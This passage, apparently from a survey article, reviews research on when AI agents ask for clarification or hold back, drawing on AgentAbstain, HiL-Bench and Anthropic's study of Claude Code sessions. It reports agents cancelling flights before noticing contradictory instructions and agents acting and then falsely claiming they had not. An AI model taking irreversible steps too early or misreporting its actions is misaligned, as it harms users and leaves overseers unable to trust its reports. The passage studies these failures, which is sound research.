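An agent can't ask everything at the start, because most gaps appear only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with rewards for finding gaps and asking relevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work, which suggests that training can reduce the weakness.

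*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other contains a single change, such as conflicting records or a broken tool, that should make the agent refuse or ask. The agent has to handle both tasks correctly to score, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same.

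On average, models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should complete but only 59% of those they should not. They were no more careful when an action would change something, such as sending an email, than when they only had to write a report. Models that could complete a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the altered version they should not complete. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores are probably out of date, but that last finding is a reason not to assume that models with better general ability will hold back when they should.

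The most worrying failures came from acting in the wrong order. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An agent that cancels an old insurance policy before buying the new one makes the same mistake. In 2.6% of the runs in which an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed it hadn't. In another 18%, it stopped without explaining why, which is harmless at first, but the user doesn't know that anything needs an answer.

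When the problem came to light during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. An independent check before each irreversible action might therefore help more than another instruction to be careful.

### How often Claude Code asks

Benchmarks use tasks that researchers designed to be unclear, so their figures don't show how often agents ask in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, which asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks got more complex, its questions increased faster than users' interruptions.

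New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that as people gain experience, they stop checking every step and watch for problems instead. That is plausible, although experienced users may also give the agent harder work.

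| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
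| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users interrupted 9% of turns, and nearly a third of those interruptions, or about three turns in a hundred, supplied context or corrections. In some of these cases, the agent probably should have asked a question. The real number of missed questions could be higher, because users don't notice every wrong assumption.

Asking more on hard tasks is a good sign, but it doesn't show that Claude Code asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that some questions may have been unnecessary or come from features such as a planning mode. The evidence is also limited because a Claude model classified the reasons, and the data cover only one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026.

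### Helpers who are always prompt and right

Most of these experiments make helping unrealistically easy. The helper in HiL-Bench is a language model that returns the correct detail immediately. Magentic-UI's test also replaced people with language models. The scripted manager in the purchasing tasks may be unavailable but is never wrong, and KnowNo's experiments assume a faithful helper. In AgentAbstain, a question ends the run, so the agent never has to use the reply.

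Ideal helpers, who answer instantly and correctly, make an experiment repeatable and separate the decision to ask from the quality of the answer. But an agent trained with them may learn to ask too often. For example, in the table of thresholds, when the wait is long and the helper is careful, an agent that is 80% sure should act, because the average loss is 20 if it acts and 37 if it asks. If it had learned from an ideal helper, it would use the 95% threshold and ask.

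The chance of receiving at least one wrong answer also grows with each question. If a helper gets 5% of answers wrong, an agent that asks about all four gaps in a task receives four correct answers only 81% of the time. An agent might catch some of the errors by checking answers against the files, but HiL-Bench does not reward learning to do this.

The Minecraft experiment did use real people, and their advice was often incomplete, which is partly why the follow-up questions helped. But even this experiment measured the expert's time from when the expert began reading the request, so it left out the time a busy person takes to notice one.

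A harder version of HiL-Bench could use the same tasks with a less reliable helper. Some answers would arrive after an hour, one in twenty would be wrong, and a few would never come. Occasionally a colleague would change the database while the agent was waiting, making a correct answer out of date. The score would combine penalties for errors, delays and use of the helper's time. To do well, an agent would have to ask early, continue with work that did not depend on the answer, and recheck the database before using the reply.
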